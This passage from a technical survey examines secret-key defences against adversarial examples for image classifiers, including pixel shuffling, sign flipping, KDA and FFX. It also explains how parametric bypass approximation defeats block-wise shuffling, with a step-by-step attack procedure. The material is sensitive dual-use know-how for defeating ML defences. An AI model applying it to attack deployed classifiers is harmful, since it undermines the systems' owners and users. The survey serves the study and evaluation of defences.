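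Suppose the network f behind the key misclassifies some image u′ within ε of the scrambled image Px. Unscrambling u′ gives x′ = P⁻¹u′, which is equally close to the original image x. The keyed classifier computes g(x′) = f(Px′) = f(u′), so it makes the same mistake. The argument also works in reverse, so the adversarial examples for f and g correspond one to one, at the same distances.

At every budget, the true robust accuracy of the keyed classifier is thus the robust accuracy of f on scrambled images, so the key can only make adversarial examples harder to find. The design does nothing to make f robust, which is an ordinary network with ordinary training. Such networks usually have almost no robust accuracy at standard budgets.

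(A sign flip needs pixel values centred on zero, such as −0.5 to 0.5, or the result falls outside the valid range. On the scale from 0 to 255, the equivalent is to replace a value v with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative. This also preserves all the distances.)

### How the first layer can absorb the key

A neural network usually starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W. Matrix multiplication is associative, so

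W(Px) = (WP)x.

The toy classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD had the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ + 0.1. If a key rearranges the input to (x₃, x₁, x₂), the score becomes 4x₃ − 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1. An unkeyed classifier with the weights −6, 2 and 4 computes the same score. The weights can absorb any keyed permutation or pattern of sign flips in this way. How much difference the key makes then depends on whether ordinary training could have produced the resulting weights WP.

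In a fully connected network, where every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every input value, it could. Write η for the step size and h for the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, before any nonlinearity. One step of gradient descent on a scrambled image changes W to

W − η · h(Px)ᵀ.

Multiplying by P on the right, and using the fact that PᵀP is the identity matrix, gives

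WP − η · hxᵀ.

This is the step that an unkeyed network with first-layer weights WP would take on the unscrambled image. If the two networks start out matched, they stay matched throughout training. The owner normally draws the initial weights independently from one distribution, so WP is exactly as likely a starting point as W. (For sign flips, the distribution must also be symmetric around zero.)

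Training with a key therefore gives the same range of classifiers, with the same probabilities, as training without one. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) calls this property equivariance and defines it for a training algorithm A, a data distribution D and a transformation G of the inputs:

A(D) has the same distribution as A(G(D)) ∘ G.

The right-hand side describes training on transformed data and then transforming every new input before classifying it, as the owner of a keyed classifier does. According to *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020), the property also holds for the common optimisers AdaGrad and Adam when G is a permutation or a pattern of sign flips. With plain gradient descent and normally distributed initial weights, it holds for any rotation of the input.

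For a fully connected network, the key adds no more diversity than a new random initialisation. An attacker who trains an unkeyed copy is as likely to succeed with a transfer attack as they would be against an undefended network whose weights they don't know.

In a convolutional network, training can't undo the key. The first layer applies the same small filter, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image. The matrix WP connects each unit to nine pixels scattered across the image, in a different pattern for each unit, and no convolutional layer can have such weights. The filters therefore have to detect edges and textures among pixels that weren't neighbours in the original image. This makes the network differ from an unkeyed one by more than its initialisation, but it also lowers accuracy. Accuracy on MNIST probably falls little because the digits are centred and simple enough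 for a fully connected network to recognise without knowing which pixels are adjacent. Shuffling pixels only within small blocks, as AprilPyone and Kiya do, keeps much of the locality.

A patch-based transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the pixel values z of each patch by one shared matrix E, the patch embedding. Suppose that the key shuffles pixels within blocks, in the same way in every block, and that the blocks coincide with the patches. The network then computes E(Pz) = (EP)z. The first layer absorbs the key exactly, and EP is a perfectly ordinary patch embedding. (This also works if several whole blocks fit into each patch. If a block covers several patches, pixels move between patches and the shared matrix cannot absorb the key.)

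For a transformer trained from scratch, the key is again equivalent to a new initialisation, this time of one layer. If the owner instead starts from a public pre-trained model, they can replace E with EP⁻¹. Since (EP⁻¹)(Pz) = Ez, the keyed model then matches the public one on every image without any retraining. This preserves accuracy but adds no protection, because an attacker can use the public model as a perfect surrogate. Only further training could make the two models differ. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) later proposed a defence in which one or more patch embeddings are themselves secret.

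### Key-based diversified aggregation

The Geneva group knew that permutation reduced accuracy on clean images. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues trained several networks, each with its own permutation, and added up their outputs. On CIFAR-10, one permuted network misclassified 47.0% of clean images and 25 together misclassified 39.0%, compared with 21% for a single undefended network.

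They then moved from pixels to the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with one coefficient for each. Flipping the signs of coefficients at random across the whole table cost about as much accuracy as permuting pixels. They therefore left the coarse patterns alone and divided the rest of the table into three regions, for fine vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. Each region is the basis for one channel of the defence, which works as follows:

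1. The software computes the DCT of the image.
2. In each channel, a secret key determines which coefficients in that channel's region change sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, a region has 16 by 16 coefficients, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns.
3. The software reverses the DCT, which gives a slightly distorted but recognisable image.
4. A network trained with that key classifies the distorted image and outputs a probability for each class. These are the "soft outputs".
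5. The software adds up the probabilities from all the networks and chooses the class with the highest total.

A channel can contain several networks with different keys, and the group tried 3 to 15 networks in all. With T for the DCT and fⱼᵢ for the i-th network in channel j, the total is

Σⱼ Σᵢ fⱼᵢ(T⁻¹PⱼᵢTx).

A second paper, *Robustification of Deep Net Classifiers by Key Based Diversified Aggregation with Pre-Filtering* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019), introduces the name key-based diversified aggregation (KDA) and adds a filter before the first step. If a pixel differs from the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood by more than a threshold, the filter replaces it with the neighbourhood's mean.

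Flipping signs in the DCT preserves the L2 distance between two images but not the other distances, because the transform mixes pixels. If the first pixel in a row of four changes by 0.04, flipping the sign of the third DCT coefficient turns this change into (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, −0.02). Its L2 length is still 0.04, but the largest change to any pixel has halved, and four pixels have changed instead of one. Only in the L2 norm, therefore, are a single channel's adversarial examples exactly as close as those of the network behind the key. This equality does not hold for the whole system, because one perturbation has to change the sum of several networks' outputs. Averaging could make the system somewhat more robust than its members, with or without keys.

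### How much of the protection came from the keys

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2020) reported the fullest tests of KDA in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*. Their main test was a C&W transfer attack with an undefended network as the surrogate. They also submitted the same images to a second undefended network with the same architecture and training data but a different random initialisation. The table gives the errors on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

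| Attack | Network under attack | Undefended, new initialisation | KDA, 3 networks | KDA, 9 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 19.5% |
| C&W, L2 | 100% | 25.09% | 22.42% | 21.04% |
| C&W, L0 | 100% | 30.71% | 24.58% | 23.03% |
| C&W, L-infinity | 100% | 25.42% | 22.80% | 21.21% |

The L2 attack raised the error by 79 points on the network it targeted but by only 4.5 points on the newly initialised one, so about 94% of its effect disappeared without a key, an ensemble or any other defence. KDA with nine networks reduced the rise further, to 1.5 points. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* acknowledges that these attacks transfer poorly "even without any special defense mechanisms".

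The attack settings explain much of this. C&W searches for the smallest change that works, so its examples lie just across the network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary will be slightly different. Raising the attack's confidence parameter pushes examples further across, and Carlini and Wagner had used this in 2017 to make them transfer. The Geneva group set the parameter to zero for the L2 attack.

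The PGD test was weaker still. It can't show much about a defended network, because the attack mostly failed even against an undefended one. PGD raised the error of the undefended VGG16 it directly attacked from 10.7% to just 16.1%. By comparison, AprilPyone and Kiya's PGD attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image at 8/255.

One of the 2019 experiments comes close to testing KDA without a key. Taran and colleagues set all the coefficients in a region to zero instead of flipping their signs. The regions were fixed, so this version had no secret. With three networks on CIFAR-10, the error under the L2 attack was 23.28%, compared with 22.42% for secret sign flips. Under the L-infinity attack it was 23.27%, compared with 22.80%. Secret sign flips therefore lowered the error by less than one percentage point in these two tests, and some of that difference may be due to the information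 lost by zeroing rather than to the keys.

The filter probably accounts for some of the other results. Without it, KDA had an error of 16.7% to 19.3% on MNIST under the L0 attack, depending on the number of networks. That is worse than the 14.2% the group later reported for an undefended network with a new initialisation. With the filter, KDA's error was about 7%. The group attributed the earlier failure to the attack's changes to a few pixels, which were as strong as the pen strokes. A median filter is good at removing such pixels.

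The same doubt applies to OnePixel, an attack that changes one, three or five pixels. It keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them and retains those that work best, using only the classifier's outputs. It raised the error of an undefended VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 10.7% to between 58% and 79%, while Taran and colleagues report 8.3% to 9.1% for KDA with nine networks. But the filter removes a few isolated, strongly altered pixels with or without a key, and they did not test it on its own.

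The group also tried a transfer attack from a second KDA system with different keys, but only with OnePixel. The error on the target rose by no more than about half a point. OnePixel rarely fools KDA even in a direct attack, so most of the transferred images probably did not fool even the second system. A gradient attack on that system, averaged over several sets of keys, would have been much more informative. The tests also did not include an ensemble of ordinary networks, which would show how much of the improvement comes from adding up several outputs.

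In one variant, another key selects which of the trained networks contribute to the sum. The group argues that this gives the attacker a combinatorial problem, but there are only 6,435 ways to choose 7 networks out of 15, and the attacker can target the average over all of them. In the tests, selection slightly increased the error. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that the usual PGD-based attacks work poorly against ensembles that choose their members at random, and presents an adaptive attack that defeats these ensembles. That attack did not target KDA, whose members also have secret keys.

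Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on KDA. This is weak evidence in its favour, because few people seem to have tried. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while the Geneva group had presented its work at computer vision and image processing conferences. The group has published its code. It left for future work the question of how much effort an attacker would need to learn or bypass the secret transformations.

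## Block-wise pixel shuffling: the design and its authors' tests

A convolutional network loses much of its accuracy when the pixels of a whole image are permuted, because this scatters neighbouring pixels. AprilPyone and Kiya, of Tokyo Metropolitan University, kept most of the accuracy by dividing the image into small blocks and shuffling values only within each block. They took the idea from image encryption for privacy, where researchers had not considered adversarial examples.

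### Image encryption for privacy

Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, trace keyed block transformations to encryption-then-compression systems. Someone who shares photographs through a social network may not want the company to see them, but the company recompresses every upload, so the encrypted image must still be compressible by JPEG. The software cuts the photograph into blocks, for example of 16 by 16 pixels, and moves the blocks around. It then rotates or mirrors them, turns about half into negatives and swaps their colour channels. JPEG compresses the result almost as well as the original.

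Tanaka (2018), in *Learnable Image Encryption*, wanted neural networks to learn from encrypted images, so that developers could train on surveillance footage without being able to recognise anyone in it. His software cuts the image into 4-by-4 blocks and splits each 8-bit colour value into its upper and lower four bits, which gives 96 values per block. It then inverts some of these values and shuffles them all, using the same pattern for every block. A network with special input layers reached 86.3% accuracy on such images from CIFAR-10, compared with 88.4% on plain images and 46.8% on images scrambled by a conventional encryption method. Only shuffling the pixels within each block gave 87.2% but left the outlines of objects visible.

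The scheme was not very secure as encryption. *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents attacks on it, and Kiya and colleagues show images that attackers partly restored. These attacks exist despite the scheme's large key space, which includes a factor of 96!, according to *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks* (2020).

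*Adversarial Test on Learnable Image Encryption* (AprilPyone, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, 2019) then tested whether the scheme also made a classifier robust. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with a large perturbation budget of about 26/255 raised the error of an undefended network from 13.7% to 100%, but raised the error of a network trained on encrypted images only from 16.6% to 26.9%.

Another of their results suggests that the attack was poorly targeted. An adversarially trained version of the encrypted network misclassified 83.0% of clean images but only 4.0% of attacked ones. That is hard to explain unless the noise contained information about the true class, which is possible because PGD uses that class to compute the noise. AprilPyone and colleagues concluded that standard adversarial training does not suit encrypted images, but it seems more likely that the noise wasn't adversarial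 for this network.

### The shuffling algorithm

The first version of the defence comes from AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*. They dropped Tanaka's four-bit split, inversion and special input layers, and kept the plain shuffling. Visible outlines don't matter here, since the aim is no longer to hide the image from people. The algorithm has five steps:

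1. Cut the colour image into blocks of M by M pixels.
2. Flatten each block into a list b of n = 3M² values, counting red, green and blue separately.
3. Use the key as the seed of a random number generator to produce a permutation v of the numbers from 1 to n.
4. Rearrange the list from every block in the same way, so that b′(k) = b(v_k).
5. Turn the lists back into blocks and put each block back in its original place.

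The owner trains an ordinary network on the shuffled images and shuffles every later input with the same key.

For example, suppose a greyscale image has the rows (10, 20, 50, 60) and (30, 40, 70, 80), and M is 2. The two blocks flatten to (10, 20, 30, 40) and (50, 60, 70, 80). If the key produces v = (3, 1, 4, 2), each new list contains the third, first, fourth and second values of the old one, in that order. The lists become (30, 10, 40, 20) and (70, 50, 80, 60), and the rows of the shuffled image are (30, 10, 70, 50) and (40, 20, 80, 60). In a colour image, a 2-by-2 block has 12 values, and shuffling can also move a value to another colour channel.

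The coarse layout of the image survives, because no value leaves its block. (Like any permutation, this one also leaves every adversarial example as close to its original image as before.)

### Bit flipping and format-preserving encryption

The full paper, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, adds two variants that change half of the values without moving any. In bit flipping, the key selects half of the n positions, and each value u at those positions becomes 255 − u in every block. If the key selects the first and fourth positions, the two lists in the example become (245, 20, 30, 215) and (205, 60, 70, 175).

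The other variant uses FFX, a method of format-preserving encryption, which turns a number into another with the same number of digits. The key again selects half of the positions, and a separate password determines the encryption. The software treats each colour value as a three-digit number, so 10 becomes 010, and its encrypted form can be anything from 000 to 999. If 10 encrypts to 731 and 40 to 052, the first list becomes (731, 20, 30, 52). The software then divides all the values by the largest one to scale them to the range 0 to 1.

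Only 256 colour values exist, so the software encrypts each of them once and uses the resulting lookup table for every image. This is a substitution cipher with an alphabet of 256 symbols. Unlike shuffling and bit flipping, FFX does not preserve the size of a perturbation, because neighbouring values such as 40 and 41 get unrelated codes. The table also has no useful gradient.

AprilPyone and Kiya write that the password does not matter, and that an attacker can assume any password, because the encrypted numbers always have three digits. The argument is odd, since a different password produces a different table. If they are right, the cipher adds no secret of its own. Otherwise, an attacker who assumes an arbitrary password has the wrong table, and an attack on FFX may fail only for that reason.

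### How many keys there are

Shuffling has n! possible keys. Bit flipping and FFX each have n!/((n/2)!)² possible keys, the number of ways to choose half of the n positions. The values in the table come from these formulas.

| Block size M | Values per block (n) | Keys for shuffling | Keys for bit flipping or FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | about 2²⁹ | 924 |
| 4 | 48 | about 2²⁰³ | about 2⁴⁵ |
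| 8 | 192 | about 2¹¹⁸⁴ | about 2¹⁸⁸ |
| 16 | 768 | about 2⁶²⁵⁹ | about 2⁷⁶³ |

AprilPyone and Kiya recommend M = 4. Shuffling then has 48! keys, or about 10⁶¹, which is too many to try. The variants have about 32 trillion keys. An attacker has to run the network to test each guess, so at a thousand guesses a second, trying all of the variants' keys would take about 1,000 years on one machine, or a year on a thousand machines. This is far less work than a search of a modern cipher's keys would take, though still a lot for an attack on one classifier.

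In a later thesis, *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access* (Maung Maung, 2022; the author's name varies between publications), AprilPyone acknowledged that an attacker can try every key when the blocks are small. The thesis's remedy is to combine shuffling with unrestricted bit flipping, which raises the number of possible keys at M = 4 to about 2²⁵¹.

### Results with a guessed key

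The main CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The white-box attacker ran 50 steps of PGD through the transformation with a guessed key. AprilPyone and Kiya measured the attack's success on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. An undefended network had 95.45% clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded on every image tested.

| Block size | Shuffling: clean accuracy | Shuffling: attack success | Bit flipping: clean accuracy | Bit flipping: attack success | FFX: clean accuracy | FFX: attack success |
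|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.45% | 9.80% | 95.32% | 9.62% | 93.67% | 1.77% |
| 4 | 91.84% | 3.30% | 93.41% | 4.64% | 92.30% | 1.96% |
| 8 | 85.12% | 4.00% | 91.54% | 84.34% | 91.99% | 1.41% |
| 16 | 76.22% | 3.42% | 92.68% | 98.98% | 91.38% | 1.60% |

Over the whole test set, FFX with M = 4 had 91.48% robust accuracy, which would be far above the best adversarially trained models if the attacks were comparable. Even at a budget of 32/255, it classified 64.86% of the images correctly.

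Larger blocks made shuffling less accurate, as expected, but the result for bit flipping was surprising. Bit flipping has vastly more keys at M = 16 than at M = 4, yet at M = 16 it failed on almost every image against an attacker with a wrong key. This may be because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. With 4-by-4 blocks, each filter is applied to only 16 different patterns of flips, which the network can learn. With 16-by-16 blocks there are 256, and it may be easiest for the network to learn features that work whether or not a value is flipped. Such a network would work with almost any key, including the attacker's.

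On ImageNet, AprilPyone and Kiya fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 with 4-by-4 blocks. Clean accuracy fell from 73.70% to between 72.18% and 72.63%, and accuracy with FFX was 71.43% under attack. Maung Maung later reported results for a PGD attack that ignores the defence. The table compares this attack's success rates with those of the attack that used a guessed key, at M = 4 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

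| Data set and transformation | PGD with a guessed key | PGD that ignores the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffling | 3.30% | 3.82% |
| CIFAR-10, bit flipping | 4.64% | 3.18% |
| CIFAR-10, FFX | 1.96% | 4.37% |
| ImageNet, shuffling | 5.69% | 8.43% |
| ImageNet, bit flipping | 6.56% | 6.36% |
| ImageNet, FFX | 3.77% | 8.86% |

An attacker who knows about the defence can still ignore it, so this knowledge should never make the best available attack worse. In four of the six cases, however, the attack with a guessed key did worse than the one that ignores the defence, so it was not the best this attacker could do. FFX also loses its lead, because the attack that ignores the defence succeeds more often against FFX than against the other two.

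The first paper's results also suggest that a guessed key helps the attacker little. At 32/255, shuffling kept 84.72% accuracy against 20 steps of ordinary PGD. Starting the same attack from random noise reduced this to 66.45%, and also running it through the shuffling with a guessed key reduced it only slightly further, to 65.05%.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried Carlini and Wagner's attack and a related one, EAD, and both had almost no success at M = 4. They set the attacks' confidence parameter to zero, as the Geneva group had, and the attacks used the wrong key to compute the decision boundary.

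Three query attacks did slightly better at M = 4, with success rates of up to 5.30% on CIFAR-10 and 6.26% on ImageNet. But the attacker could query the network only through a transformation with their own key, so the responses came from a different classifier from the one they needed to fool.

### Searching for the key

AprilPyone and Kiya also designed several adaptive attacks and tested them all on CIFAR-10 with M = 4. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

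| Attack | Shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, tested on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random keys, tested on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Key search by swapping | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Inverse transformation | 3.87% | 78.22% | not reported |
| EOT over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Transfer from a surrogate with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

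In the simplest search, the attacker tries random keys on one image, up to 20,000 times, and stops as soon as the network classifies it correctly. A wrong key can easily pass this test. Kiya and colleagues tried 100 wrong keys on closely related models and found an average accuracy of 20.15% for shuffling, 12.50% for bit flipping and 18.45% for FFX. The search will therefore typically end with a useless key after five to eight tries. Testing each key on a batch of images avoids this problem, but random guesses almost never come close to the right key.

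In the swap-based search, the attacker starts with a random key pattern and measures the network's accuracy on 128 images. The attacker then swaps two entries and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. The 48 entries form 1,128 pairs, and the attacker goes through all of them ten times, which takes 11,280 measurements. For bit flipping, the search tests at most about one key in three billion, but PGD with the resulting key fooled the network on 77.76% of the images.

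The search works because a nearly correct key is nearly as good as the correct one. Each position the attacker gets right makes the network a little more accurate, so the attacker can work out the positions one at a time. This would fail against a good cipher such as AES, where decrypting with a single wrong key bit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does.

FFX and bit flipping have the same number of keys, so the size of the key space cannot explain why the search failed on FFX. The attacker may have had the wrong password, or PGD may have failed because the lookup table has no useful gradient.

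For shuffling, the measurements were probably too coarse. Accuracy on 128 images changes in steps of 0.8 percentage points, so putting one value out of 48 in the right place may not register at all. The loss would show smaller improvements. The thoroughness of the search also matters a great deal. Maung Maung reports that swapping only adjacent entries gave 3.80% success on bit flipping, one pass through all the pairs gave 28.73%, and ten passes gave 77.76%. The failure of one search on shuffling is therefore weak evidence that a better one would fail too. (Rusu and colleagues later avoided the search altogether with parametric bypass approximation.)

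AprilPyone and Kiya reply that the search is possible only if the attacker has the weights, and that the key it finds works for only one model. But their own white-box attacker has the weights. The search also needs only the network's accuracy with a guessed key, so if a service lets users supply their own keys, an attacker could in principle run it with about 1.4 million queries.

### Inverse transformation, EOT and transfer

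In the inverse transformation attack, the attacker scrambles the image with an estimated key, runs PGD on the scrambled image and unscrambles the result. The estimate came from the swap-based search, so the success rates are unsurprisingly almost the same. In both versions of the paper, AprilPyone and Kiya describe the success rate as very low for bit flipping as well as shuffling, which contradicts the 78.22% in their results.

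They left out FFX because the attack visibly distorted the images. Such distortion is expected with a substitution cipher, since a small change to an encrypted value can become a large one after decryption.

The expectation over transformation (EOT) attack sums the gradients for 30 different keys. This suits defences that draw a new transformation for every image, but here the owner uses only one key. The other keys give gradients for a classifier that nobody uses and that misclassifies most images, so the attack's low success rates are weak evidence that the defence is robust.

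The transfer attack, which runs PGD on a surrogate model with the attacker's own key, is a better test. It had the highest success rates of the adaptive attacks against shuffling and FFX, but these were only 5.07% and 6.41% respectively.

### The journal version and the claim that nobody can extract the key

The preprint dates from October 2020, and the journal version appeared in March 2021 with the same main results. Its main addition is a discussion of obfuscated gradients, in which AprilPyone and Kiya now accept that their defence obfuscates gradients. They call it "hard-obfuscating" because the attacker has to guess a key first. They also report that both white-box and black-box attacks succeed on every image when the attacker has the correct key, so the protection depends entirely on the key.

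To show what the key does, they plot how the loss of a shuffling-defended network changes along the attack's gradient direction and a random direction. With the correct key, the loss rises steeply, as it does for an undefended network. With a wrong key, it stays close to zero, and only 3 of 10,000 samples on the plotted surface are misclassified. But the plot covers only two directions, so an attacker without the key might still find a better one.

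The journal version is also more cautious about deployment. Both versions describe two settings. In the first, the owner stores the key with the classifier, as in a self-driving car. In the second, users must supply the key with each request, as in an image-recognition service. The journal version adds that black-box attacks are possible in the first setting, because the attacker sees answers computed with the correct key. AprilPyone and Kiya suggest an ensemble of keyed models as a remedy for this, and run black-box tests only in the second setting. Maung Maung states the limitation more bluntly, writing that the defence has no information advantage over attackers who use only the classifier's scores or decisions, and that such attacks may defeat it.

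Both versions still claim that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data. This requirement comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), where it means that an attacker cannot learn anything about the secret by querying the system. Bit flipping fails this requirement in AprilPyone and Kiya's own tests, because the swap-based search recovers a usable key. For shuffling and FFX, the evidence for the claim is that a few fairly simple searches failed. The thesis adds that the owner must keep the transformed images secret, as in the Geneva group's design.

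In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) tested a later version of the defence. They fine-tuned vision transformers on shuffled images and reached 83.40% clean accuracy on ImageNet with 4-by-4 blocks, about 1.7 points below the undefended model. Their attacker has less information than in the earlier tests, knowing the algorithm, the architecture, the training data and the public pre-trained model, but not the weights of the defended network. Against the fully fine-tuned models, adversarial examples from a surrogate with a guessed key again worked less well than examples from the public model, which has no key.

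## How block-wise shuffling was broken without the key

AprilPyone and Kiya's searches failed to find the key for pixel shuffling, but an attacker who has the classifier's weights doesn't need it. Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in 2022 with parametric bypass approximation (PBA). The attacker trains a small new layer to replace the secret shuffling, then attacks the new layer and the classifier together.

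### Training a layer to replace the shuffling

Write f_θ for the stolen classifier with weights θ, and h_ψ for the new layer with weights ψ. The attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for

ψ* = the ψ that minimises the average of L(f_θ(h_ψ(x)), y) over the training pairs (x, y),

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss. The owner solved almost the same problem when training the classifier, except that the owner fixed the shuffling and adjusted θ. The attack has five steps:

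1. Obtain the classifier's weights and freeze them.
2. Put the trainable layer in front of the classifier, where the shuffling would normally be.
3. Feed in ordinary labelled images and adjust only the new layer, until the classifier recognises them.
4. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) or any other attack on the combination, which has a usable gradient from end to end.
5. Submit the resulting images to the real classifier, which shuffles them with the true key.

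The attacker never runs the secret transformation and sends no queries before the last step. This attack fits AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model, in which a white-box attacker has the weights because, as they write, someone may steal a model that its owner shares.

Rusu and colleagues built their own version of the defence for CIFAR-10, with the recommended 4-by-4 blocks. They used a much larger network and better data augmentation, and reached about 97% clean accuracy, compared with 91.84% in the original paper. For the new layer they used a single linear layer without biases, designed around the block structure. Since every block has the same permutation, this presumably means one 48-by-48 matrix for all 64 blocks, with 2,304 entries to learn. (They describe shuffling "pixel positions", so they may have kept each pixel's three colour values together. That would reduce the number of keys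 from 48! to 16!, or about 2⁴⁴, but a 48-by-48 matrix can represent either kind of shuffling.)

The matrix started as the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. Training took 300 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 275, 285, 290 and 295.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the key swaps them. The stolen classifier computes a score from the swapped image with the weights (3, −1), and a positive score means "cat". The score is therefore 3x₂ − x₁, which an unkeyed classifier with the weights (−1, 3) would compute from the original image.

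The attacker knows (3, −1) but not the swap, and puts a 2-by-2 matrix H in front. The combination gives the right score for every image if

(3, −1)H = (−1, 3).

If H has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), this requires c = 3a + 1 and d = 3b − 3. The attacker can choose a and b freely, so infinitely many matrices work:

- The rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the swap itself.
- The rows (1, 0) and (4, −3) leave the first pixel alone and replace the second with a mixture of both.
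- The rows (−0.2, 1.2) and (0.4, 0.6) are what gradient descent finds if it starts from the identity.

Each gradient descent step adds a multiple of (3, −1)ᵀxᵀ to H, so H always equals the identity plus (3, −1)ᵀu for some row vector u. Only u = (−0.4, 0.4) gives the right score, and it produces the last matrix.

The attacker needs only labelled images to find H. If the owner trained (3, −1) to the lowest possible loss on swapped images, then (−1, 3) has the lowest possible loss on the same images unswapped. If no other weights achieve that loss, minimising it over H gives (3, −1)H = (−1, 3).

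Suppose the image is (0.50, 0.20), with a score of 0.10, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05. The gradient of the score through any of the three matrices is (−1, 3), so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This gives (0.55, 0.15), with a score of −0.10, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". An attacker who ignored the key would use the gradient (3, −1) and do the opposite, which would give (0.45, 0.25) and raise the score to 0.30.

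In this example the attacker can reproduce the classifier's behaviour exactly without learning the key. Keeping the key secret would be just as useless if it permuted 48 values, as long as the attacker could find a suitable matrix.

### Why gradient descent worked when swapping did not

The swap-based search tried to recover the permutation itself by exchanging two entries at a time, but its result fooled the network on only 3.70% of images.

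Gradient descent can adjust a matrix entry gradually, whereas a swap either happens or doesn't. If sending a little of the value at position 30 to position 7 lowers the loss slightly, gradient descent sends a little more at the next step. Each batch of images gives the slope of the loss for all 2,304 entries at once, while each measurement in the swap-based search shows only whether one swap helped. The loss also responds to improvements too small to change any prediction.

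The attacker also has far more acceptable answers. Only one of the 48! permutations is the key, while a whole plane of matrices would work in the toy example. A real network restricts the choice more, because its first layer computes many features instead of a single score. But the attacker still only needs a matrix that makes the network respond to ordinary images roughly as it does with the true key.

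Part of the difference may be due to the number of images processed. PBA's 300 epochs use 15 million images, counting repeats, while the swap-based search used about 1.4 million. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to succeed with a real network, whose loss can have many local minima. Rusu and colleagues report that they needed the small initial learning rate for stable training.

PBA was tested only on shuffling. Bit flipping should be no harder, since a linear layer with biases can represent the change from v to 255 − v exactly. FFX uses a lookup table, which no linear layer can represent, so the attacker would have to learn a nonlinear function of each colour value.

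### The result

Rusu and colleagues combined four attacks: PGD, a version of PGD that aims at several wrong classes, Square Attack and AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all four. The table compares PBA with transfer attacks from three ordinary surrogate models that don't use shuffling.

| Model used to compute the attack | Robust accuracy, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2, ε = 0.5 |
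|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 60.65% | 90.41% |
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 30.61% | 85.29% |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 21.17% | 69.00% |
| Stolen classifier with the learned layer (PBA) | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PBA defeated the defence completely. In the L-infinity norm, PGD alone was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. (The same method left LINAC, Rusu and colleagues' own keyed defence, with 35.32% robust accuracy in that norm.)

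Without PBA, accuracy under the L2 attacks would still have looked respectable, at 69%. In the L-infinity norm, however, the transfer attacks were already a serious problem. The attacker in the third row reduces accuracy to 21.17% using only a robust model of the kind researchers publish, without the key or the weights. The best adversarially trained models keep about 75% accuracy against attackers who know everything about them. AprilPyone and Kiya's own transfer attack, which used a surrogate with a guessed key, had succeeded on only 5.07% of images.

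Shuffling within blocks also has a weakness that may explain why attacks from ordinary models work so well. If an attacker adds the same amount to all 48 values in a block, shuffling does not affect the change, whatever the key. In symbols, Pδ = δ for every permutation P and every δ that is constant within each block. An attacker can therefore make each of the 64 blocks in a CIFAR-10 image slightly brighter or darker, and the change will reach the network intact. Adversarial examples for robust models tend to have smoother changes over larger areas than those for ordinary models, so more of each change should survive the shuffling.

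### Transfer between models with different keys

If every owner has a different key, an attack on one model might still work on another. Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They trained several ResNet-18 networks, some on ordinary images and others on shuffled ones, and ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately. The table gives the accuracy that remained under one of them, a version of PGD. (In the right-hand column, Square Attack did somewhat more damage in three of the four rows, leaving between 78.89% and 83.58%.)

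| Target | Examples from an undefended ResNet-18 | Examples from a ResNet-18 with 4-by-4 shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 85.35% |
| 4-by-4 shuffling, different key | 2.71% | 69.99% |
| 8-by-8 shuffling | 6.25% | 81.7% |
| 16-by-16 shuffling | 41.84% | 87.08% |

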